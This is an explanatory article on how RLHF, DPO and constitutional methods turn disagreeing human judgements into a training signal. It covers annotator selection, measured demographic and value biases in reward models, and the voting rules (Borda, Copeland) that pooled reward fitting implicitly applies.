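# Whose values a fine-tuned model should serve: weighting and combining stakeholder preferences in RLHF

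## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model toward answers that people judge better than the alternatives. It became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT this way, and developers of most leading chat models have since used some version of it.

People often disagree about which answer is better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One possible reply bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another first says that panic is a normal reaction, then suggests one quick run-through, choosing the one or two points that matter most, and resting. The advice is nearly the same, but some people would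 find the first reply bracing and the second cloying, while others would find the first cold. Neither group is mistaken. Training determines which style a chat model leans towards. The same procedure shapes how the model answers questions about religion or child-rearing, where disagreements are deeper.

### From prompts to judgements

A language model begins as a base model, which only continues text. Lambert gave a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush's name, then moved on to an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Developers first correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on example answers until it reliably responds to questions. RLHF comes next and works on whole answers, showing the model what to avoid as well as what to produce.

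The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers using OpenAI's online test page, capped at 200 per customer. The annotators, who judge the answers, wrote the rest. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, collecting judgements used 33,000, and the final tuning used 31,000.

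About 40 contractors worked as annotators. For each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine answers, and the team split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers yielded 36 comparisons. To save money, the team had only one annotator judge most comparisons. Annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a second annotator would have reversed many of the recorded judgements. The next stage uses a list of triples, each containing a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The standard training formula does not include who made each choice. Training one model on everyone's judgements without recording who made which is called pooled training.

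### The reward model

The comparisons cover a tiny share of the answers a model could give. To generalise from them, developers train a reward model, a second language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number. The usual bridge between numbers and judgements is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how preferences arise from scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

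Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer to the second. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities.

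Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable, by minimising the logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $D$ for the dataset, $y_w$ for the answer that won a comparison, $y_l$ for the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. The loss is small when the reward model scores winning answers well above losing ones.

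Suppose that 100 annotators compare the two replies to the panicking presenter, and 70 prefer the warm one. If the scores are free to take any value, the loss is lowest when the warm reply leads by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points. The lead would be the same whether 70 people always wanted warmth and 30 always wanted bluntness, or all 100 wavered and each chose warmth seven times in ten. One score per answer describes everyone fairly in the second case but hides a split in the first. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies the mathematics of voting to this problem, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual reading treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Where people really differ, fitting the reward model amounts to holding a vote. In an idealised case, that vote ranks answers by their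 Borda score, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

### Tuning against the score

The last step changes the chat model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy: a rule, written $\pi$, that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward whatever scored well. The goal is

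$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $D$ now stands for the collection of tuning prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drift. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones (the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new policy's answers). The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, a policy can drift toward odd text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

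This problem has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, and a final rescaling makes the total come to one. Go back to the presenter, and assume that the two replies were equally likely before tuning. With $\beta = 1$, the warm reply ends up ahead by 7 to 3, which happens to reproduce the split among the annotators. With $\beta = 0.5$ its share of the two rises to 84%. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are about 4,800 to 1, and the 30 people who wanted bluntness will practically never get it. Real training only approximates this optimum, but Halpern and colleagues draw the same general lesson: hard optimisation can turn a small gap in scores into a large shift in behaviour. (They define $\beta$ the other way up, so in their formulas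 a larger value means harder optimisation.)

The recipe worked by its own measure, since annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Annotators who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is decent evidence against overfitting to the 40 original annotators, but weak evidence about anyone else's preferences, because the new annotators came from the same contracting firms.

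### Skipping the reward model, or the human

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal with fewer parts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran the solution above in reverse. Given a tuned policy, they solved for the score that would have produced it, which is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the logistic loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

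$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

A developer can minimise this on the comparison data without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In tests on summarisation, dialogue and control of sentiment, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as the longer procedure or better. It handles disagreement the same way, because it keeps the same data, the Bradley–Terry assumption and the role of $\beta$.

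The judge can change too. AI feedback means preference labels that come from a language model instead of a person. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's reading of about ten written principles, the "constitution". They first had a model draft answers to hostile prompts, criticise each draft against a principle and rewrite it, and they fine-tuned on the rewrites. Then they showed a model pairs of answers together with a principle and asked, as a multiple-choice question, which answer fitted it better. These verdicts went into one dataset with human judgements of helpfulness, and from there the pipeline ran as before. (A developer can also ask the model to judge as a described person or group would, which makes it a simulated annotator.)

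Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants tuned on human labels for harm. The comparison is slightly biased toward the new method, because the researchers told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and the older assistants were evasive.

Written principles are easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels, but somebody has to choose them. Bai and colleagues say they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way, and that a larger set of stakeholders, meaning people with a claim to influence the model's behaviour, should redo the work. Using fewer principles doesn't remove the choice. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes an experiment with a constitution whose only principle was to do what is best for humanity. The resulting preference model was slightly worse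 at discouraging particular bad traits than one built on targeted principles, and the short constitution left large moral questions to an opaque AI model.

### What preference tuning still does

RLHF is a smaller part of training than it was in 2022. Lambert now lists three methods that developers apply after training the base model: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (RLHF, DPO and related methods) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last method, a program checks the result, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. Lambert says most of the recent innovation is in this method.

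Some developers leave preferences out of training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage without RLHF, because every training prompt had an unambiguous automatic check and a learned reward model would have added noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that people training models for reasoning and agent work often skip preference tuning, although they usually start from a model already fine-tuned by someone else. Other developers use both preferences and automatic checks. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained at length on reasoning problems before a final stage that mixed automatic checks with preference-based reward models. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts preference tuning before a reinforcement learning stage that uses both automatic checks and a model acting as judge.

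None of this solves the original problem, because no program can check whether the panicking presenter should get the blunt reply or the warm one. Training on automatically checkable answers takes over where there is a right answer, but preference data, human or artificial, remains the main training signal elsewhere. Lambert adds that the large laboratories increasingly use RLHF to fit a model's character to their products, which is a choice about values as much as style.

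A written specification of how a model should behave may not settle such cases in advance. Halpern and colleagues argue that in constitutional methods, the text itself comes from combining people's views about principles, and somebody must still use discretion when two principles conflict.

### Where values enter

Four choices in the pipeline affect whose values the model learns: whom to ask, what to ask them, how to combine their answers, and how strongly to optimise the model for the combined result.

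OpenAI chose its annotators with a screening test that covered how well they spotted sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, so candidates who disagreed with the researchers were less likely to be hired. The resulting annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The choice of prompts also matters because it determines which questions get judged. OpenAI drew the customers whose prompts it used from a waitlist initially seeded with its own employees.

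The instructions annotators receive can matter as much as who the annotators are. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished model. The same person could follow both instructions and choose a different answer from the same pair each time. They also asked annotators to reward humility about uncertain facts, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic traced an earlier assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

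Minority preferences can disappear when annotators' answers are combined. Pooled training counts each comparison once, so people who supply more comparisons have more influence. Many developers also reduce each pair to its majority verdict before training, which makes a 51–49 split look the same as a 99–1 split. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average annotator is always the right target. For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, they suggested giving more weight to annotators from that group.

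The strength of optimisation is the least obvious of the four. Ouyang and colleagues added the drift penalty to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. In the presenter example, though, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 turned a 70% majority into near-unanimity with the same annotators and votes.

### Annotators, users, outsiders and developers

The people who make these choices are mostly not the people affected by them. Annotators are paid to judge answers, usually without knowing who wrote the prompt or why. The prompts come from users, who in OpenAI's case included both customers who built products on the model and the end users of those products. Their interests can conflict. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to maximise the time people spend on a platform. People who never use the model can also be affected, for example when it writes about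 their community for someone else. In the InstructGPT project, these outsiders' interests were represented mainly through annotators, whom OpenAI had selected partly for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups.

Developers influence all four choices. They write the instructions, hire the annotators and set $\beta$, and the InstructGPT researchers said they were also aligning the model to their own preferences. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue that an organisation that builds applications with RLHF must justify whose preferences it included and how it weighed them. They also observe that developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, which makes such justifications hard to check.

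Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences. They suggested models that different groups could condition on their own values. People who prefer blunt replies and people who prefer warm ones would then not have to receive the same reply. This would leave open which groups get such a model, and it would do little for people outside those groups, who have to live with the effects of models that others chose.

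## Whose judgements reward models carry

Even if a developer never assigns weights to groups, the reward model fits some people's judgements better than others'. The most obvious cause is the choice of annotators, but the instructions, the prompts and the underlying language model also matter. Researchers have been measuring the combined effect since 2023.

### Two annotator pools from 2022

OpenAI found its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with people doing the task full-time. Ouyang and colleagues settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so their own preferences could also enter the data this way, as well as through the written instructions. More than 96% of the dataset was in English. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar,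 Durmus and colleagues, 2023) summarises OpenAI's published figures on the annotators, who were predominantly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated, with almost nobody aged 65 or over.

OpenAI hired a separate group to help test the finished model and did not screen them. Its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the original, screened annotators, so screening did not visibly increase agreement. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the training annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the annotators they had learned from, so swapping one contractor for another within this pool would have changed little. But about 70% of the prompts asked for generated text, open-ended answers or brainstorming, and average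 agreement on such tasks can be decent even when annotators disagree sharply on the few that touch religion or politics.

Anthropic gave its annotators much more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to test a training method without defining "helpful" or "harmless", so they mostly let crowdworkers interpret both words "as they see fit". Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. On one task they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. On another they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which counted as the worse one. Anthropic assessed the workers on the quality of their dialogues and did not select them for agreement. About 20 of them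 supplied roughly 80% of the data.

The question crowdworkers were asked made a large difference. Reward models trained mainly on one of these tasks did much worse than chance at predicting choices on the other, because a reply that helps with a robbery, for example, ranks high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness. Training on a mixture of both datasets fixed this, but somebody had to choose the mixture. Both companies gave a few people a lot of discretion. OpenAI's researchers exercised much of it through written instructions, while Anthropic left much of it to about 20 crowdworkers and their own sense of what harm is.

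Neither account identifies the people who annotate for today's products. Santurkar and colleagues noted in 2023 that the datasets and crowdworkers behind OpenAI's production systems were not public, so they could not trace a model's opinions to particular annotators. Outside researchers have had to test finished models instead. The reward models in the studies below are all publicly downloadable, so the results apply to the private reward models behind commercial chat products only by analogy.

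### Comparing a model with the public

Santurkar and colleagues used opinion polls as their benchmark. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, along with the answers and demographic details of thousands of respondents. From these they calculated the distribution of answers to each question for the US public and for each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

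To get a comparable distribution from a language model, they showed it the question with lettered options and read off the probability that it gave to each letter. They set refusals aside and rescaled the rest to add up to one. Then they measured how far apart the two distributions were. Survey answers usually have an order, from "a great deal" to "not at all", so they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement of probability along the scale that turns one distribution into the other. Alignment over a set of questions $Q$ is

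$$\mathcal{A}(D_1,D_2;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{WD}\big(D_1(q),D_2(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two distributions and $N$ is the number of options. Suppose that every respondent picks the first of four options. A model that puts all its probability on the second option has moved one step out of a possible three and scores 0.67. A model that puts everything on the last option scores 0.

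A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options gets an alignment score of 0.83 against a public that splits 40–30–20–10, even though the model favours none of them. A high score can therefore reflect either agreement or indifference, and differences between groups are more informative than the absolute level.

The team tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, some of them untuned and others tuned on human feedback. All nine were further from the US public as a whole than any of the 60 groups was. On most topics, the distance was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Alignment with selected groups shows how tuned and untuned models differed:

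| Group | OpenAI davinci (untuned) | OpenAI text-davinci-003 (tuned) | AI21 j1-grande (untuned) | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

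Untuned models came closest to moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's tuned models came closer to liberal, educated and well-off people than to others, which fits the published description of the InstructGPT annotators. It's tempting to conclude that the annotators' opinions had passed into the model, but Santurkar and colleagues stop short of that, since they didn't know who had annotated for the models they tested. AI21's tuned model stayed closest to moderates. Even so, its alignment with very conservative respondents fell while its alignment with liberals barely moved, a shift in the same direction as OpenAI's and about half the size. (AI21's "untuned" model may already have had some tuning, so that comparison is rough.)

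OpenAI's tuned model was also further from every group in the table, including liberals, than the untuned one. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while real liberals disagree with one another. When the researchers sharpened each group's answers toward its most common opinion, the model matched the sharpened versions of liberals and moderates well. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Hard optimisation would be expected to reduce a divided group's views to the most common one, as in the presenter example with a low $\beta$.

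The political lean varied by topic. OpenAI models that leaned liberal overall matched conservatives on religion. All nine models represented some groups poorly, including widowed people, frequent churchgoers and people over 65. The data covers only the United States, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict its responses in ordinary conversation. Santurkar and colleagues did not propose a perfect match with the public as a goal, since that would mean reproducing the public's prejudices.

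### Reward models against the same surveys

These tests measured finished chat models, in which the effects of the reward model, the reference policy and the strength of optimisation are mixed together. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested the reward model alone. For each survey question, Elle fed the reward model every possible answer in turn and converted the scores $r(q,c)$ into a distribution:

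$$P(c\mid q)=\frac{\exp r(q,c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp r(q,c')}$$

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Elle ran seven open reward models in 2024: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, UltraRM and three from the OpenAssistant project. The comparison used 493 of the Pew questions and answers from participants in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chat models and feedback on them.

Alignment with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of OpenAssistant's two Pythia models. These levels depended far more on the reward model than on the demographic group. The order of the groups was much steadier across models. Elle ranked the groups by alignment separately for each reward model, and the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67 on the Pew questions, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The rankings were most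 similar for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05).

Elle argues that the order is what matters for training, and that seven models with the same bias could pass it on to many chat models. Training does depend on how a reward model ranks answers, but no policy trains on the ranking of demographic groups, which Elle computed afterwards as a summary.

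The reward models Elle tested aligned most closely with people from the American South and people with less formal education. This is surprising because the 2023 results found OpenAI's tuned models closest to almost the opposite group. Both findings can be right, because Elle tested different models, trained on different data, and examined scores instead of finished behaviour. Together, they count against any general claim that preference training makes models reflect the views of liberal, highly educated people.

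Elle also looked for stereotypes. One test item describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Beaver never gave its top score to an "unknown" answer on this test, while the smaller Pythia model strongly favoured such answers. A second test offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant sentence. UltraRM, which was among the most accurate models on the first test, tended to score the stereotyped sentence highest on the second. Three of the models gave all three kinds of sentence similar scores, even those that made no sense in context, so their apparent fairness may partly reflect weak comprehension.

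Elle tested a simple remedy, which is to tell the reward model whose views to represent. Most reward models matched a demographic group better without the three kinds of prompt that described it.

### One answer, two scores

Surveys measure opinions, but a reward model can also treat users differently when the request does not involve opinion. Demir, Shen and colleagues tested this directly in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026). The team, mostly at Meta, built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as black or white, or as female or male. They kept the 1,737 pairs for which the difference should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. AI models wrote and labelled the pairs, following a policy the team had developed with domain experts.

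A small chat model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers discarded answers containing any racial or gendered word on a fixed list, so that the same text could fit either person. They scored each remaining answer under both prompts with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model. The same answer scored higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8%. The average advantage was about 0.24 points in both cases.

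Most of that advantage is harmless in training. Training compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so if the reward model adds 0.24 points to every answer to a white user, the addition cancels out. But the advantage also depended on which prompt had produced the answer. Answers written for the white prompt scored 0.331 points higher under that prompt than under the black one, while answers written for the black prompt scored only 0.153 points higher under the white one. Demir and colleagues take half the gap between these figures, about 0.09 points, as a bonus for matching the answer to the prompt's demographic label, even though nothing in the request calls for a match. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15. This bonus varies between answers to the same prompt, so it does not cancel out, and it teaches the policy to write differently for different people.

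To check whether this happens in practice, the team took a model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts without any reference to people and tuned it for 1,000 steps on the Skywork scores. The reward on unrelated prompts rose. Differences between demographic groups also grew in a test of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and AI judges rated the answers as less even-handed in substance, tone and assumed competence. The best of the team's four remedies swapped the demographic words in an answer and compared both groups' answers under a single prompt. It slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it.

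This evidence covers one reward model and two attributes, each with two values, and people can reasonably disagree about which requests deserve identical answers. The scoring test is unusually well controlled, though, because the text of the answer never changed. The preference may have come from the annotators or from the language model Skywork was built on, and the test doesn't show which.

### What the base model brings

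Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed up that second possibility. They began with ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. In earlier work, they had found that a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

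To go beyond single words, they used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency (individual goals, as in "success" or "skills") and communion (relationships, as in "friends" or "family"). Over 27 positive versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Over 27 negative versions, about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The difference was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, and even the Llama-based models' top ten answers contained more communion words than agency words on average.

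The same split appeared in the probabilities of the underlying language models, both before and after instruction tuning. To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues reused the algebra behind DPO, in which the log-ratio of two policies acts as a reward. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to a word, $\log q-\log p$ is the reward that would turn the first model into the second. On its own, this measure picks out junk. A fragment that rises from one in a billion to one in a million gains 6.9 points, although neither model would ever produce it, while a word that rises from 10% to 40% gains only 1.4. So they weighted the difference by the average probability:

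$$\mathrm{MWLR}=\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

The common word now scores 0.35 and the fragment almost zero. On this measure, "Freedom" most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma model, and "Love" was second from the opposite end, after a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the gap mostly widened as the models got larger.

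Different preference data could still explain why the ten reward models differ, so the team also trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same comparisons, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. If reward models only recorded what annotators preferred, the two should have ended up with the same scores. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Using a different preference dataset made little difference, but with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, the gap became small.

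That threshold may not hold elsewhere. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned toward communion even more than Gemma's, and 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between them and either of the other two families. A pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed markedly, but their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too. The evidence also rests mostly on one-word answers, although longer answers in the team's earlier work showed similar patterns. A closed gap would show only that two reward models agree with each other, because neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is the right answer and the researchers did not ask the annotators which they would choose.

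Within those limits, this is the best evidence that hiring different annotators cannot remove every bias, because the scores differed even though the annotators' data was identical. The base model's leanings can also influence the finished product through the drift penalty, which keeps the policy close to a starting point that normally comes from a base model. The reward model that is supposed to correct those leanings may share them.

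Dataset size matters most for small groups. A small community is unlikely to have 100,000 comparisons to train its own reward model, so that model would probably keep more of the base model's leanings than one trained on a large general dataset.

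## What one reward model does when annotators disagree

Annotators can disagree even when they are carefully hired and the dataset is large. A reward model trained on their pooled preferences still gives each answer one score, and where they disagree, that score is in effect the result of a vote. The Bradley–Terry loss determines the voting rule, whether or not the developer had one in mind.

### Two communities and three answers

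In this example, a prompt has three candidate answers, X, Y and Z. Community A makes up 60% of the annotators, and all its members rank X first, Y second and Z third. Community B makes up the other 40%, and all its members rank Y first, Z second and X third. Annotators always choose according to these rankings. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column. Each answer's Borda score is the average of the shares in its row.

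| | Over X | Over Y | Over Z | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

X wins both of its head-to-head votes, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But Y has the highest Borda score, because every annotator prefers it to Z, while 40% put X last. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these shares puts Y 0.31 points above X, and X 1.24 points above Z. Those scores imply that 58% of annotators prefer Y to X, although only 40% do. More judgements from the same two communities would not correct this error, because it doesn't come from a small sample.

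### Why the scores follow Borda

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda score when the fit can assign any score to each answer. The central equation had already appeared in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on calculating tournament results.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Fix one prompt, and let $D$ be the pool from which the developer draws both answers in each comparison. Write $P(y\succ z)$ for the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. With unlimited data, the logistic loss becomes

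$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

At the lowest point of the loss, a tiny change to any one answer's score makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. Working out that derivative for an answer $y$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big)\big]$$

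where $r^*$ is the fitted score. The left-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The right-hand side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict for $y$ against a random rival. (A draw can pick the same answer twice, which counts as a tie. With equally common answers, this doesn't affect the order.) The fit therefore gets each answer's average win rate right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. In the example, the fitted scores predict that X wins 42% of its comparisons with Y and 78% of those with Z. The true figure is 60% for both, and so is the average of the two predictions.

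The right-hand side rises whenever $r^*(y)$ rises, because $\sigma$ is increasing. One answer therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum, which isn't always true. If X and Y are the only answers and everyone prefers X, raising X's score relative to Y's always lowers the loss, so the gap between the scores grows without bound. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a minimum without changing the ranking by Borda score.

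The assumption that each answer's score can be set freely is harder to defend, because a real reward model computes every score with the same parameters. Raising one answer's score therefore moves others too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that compute the score as a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. It constructs cases in which every annotator prefers one answer but the fitted model scores the other higher, which Borda never does. This can happen because the same few parameters have to fit all the comparisons, and the unanimous pair may have little influence on the overall fit. Real training usually adjusts the features as well, so the linear case is a simplification, but the paper cites later work that extends the failure to richer models.

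The theorem is therefore best read as describing what pooled training tends towards. A small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues suggests that the tendency is real. Each "answer" was a number between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an answer below 0.8 at its own number. In half the judgements, an answer above 0.8 was worth twice its number, and in the other half it was worth zero. The average value rose steadily across the whole range, but the Borda score dropped at 0.8 from about 0.9 to 0.45. Ordinary preference learning produced scores that closely followed the Borda score rather than the average value.

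### Taking the majority verdict first

When developers keep only the majority verdict on each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit follows a different voting rule, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule. It ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. This follows from the proof above, because once every share is 0 or 1, an answer's average win rate is the fraction of its rivals that it beats.

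In the example, X beats two rivals, Y beats one and Z beats none, so X now comes first. The annotators and their judgements are the same, but a step that looks like data cleaning has changed the winner. The majority gets its first choice, but the 40% who put X last no longer affect the result.

When only one annotator judges each pair, as in most of the InstructGPT data, there is no majority label. The reward model itself then averages the annotators' judgments across comparisons it treats as similar.

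It is unclear how often the two rules disagree in practice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if one set of Bradley–Terry scores correctly describes the whole population's votes, the answer with the top score is also the Condorcet winner. The rules can therefore conflict only in a population like A and B, whose votes no single set of scores can reproduce. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF respects majorities under fairly mild assumptions about people's preferences, and that this helps explain why it works well despite its poor results in voting theory. That seems plausible for prompts on which people mostly agree, but it is less reassuring for contested ones, where stable communities with opposed rankings are most likely.

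### Near-duplicate answers

Now suppose that community A grows to 70% of the annotators. X's Borda score is 0.70 and Y's is 0.65, the average of 30% and 100%, so X wins. Then somebody adds a paraphrase of Z, the least popular answer, and annotators treat it exactly as they treat Z. X beats the paraphrase 70% of the time, so X's average stays at 0.70. Everyone prefers Y to the paraphrase, so Y's average rises to 0.77, and Y wins even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

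Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit has this weakness in general, even when answers are only approximately the same. The problem is likely with chat models because the answers sampled for a prompt often express the same few ideas in different words. The number of versions of each idea depends on the model that generated them and on how the developer filtered them. Anyone who controls the pool of answers can therefore influence the result without changing any annotator's judgements.

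Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. A crowd of paraphrases then shares roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. If Z and its copy share one answer's weight in the example, X is back in front by 0.70 to 0.65. (Majority labels would also have kept X on top here, since it still wins every head-to-head vote.)

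Procaccia and colleagues tested this on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, romance had the highest average score on the original dataset, but art overtook it once the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted method, the average scores for all three topics barely changed. The researchers built this case to show the problem, and they say it doesn't show how common such duplicates are in real datasets. The weighted method also requires a measure of distance between texts. One annotator may see two replies that differ only in the word "sorry" as duplicates, while another sees an important difference, so the developer has to decide which differences count.

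### From small gaps to near-certainty

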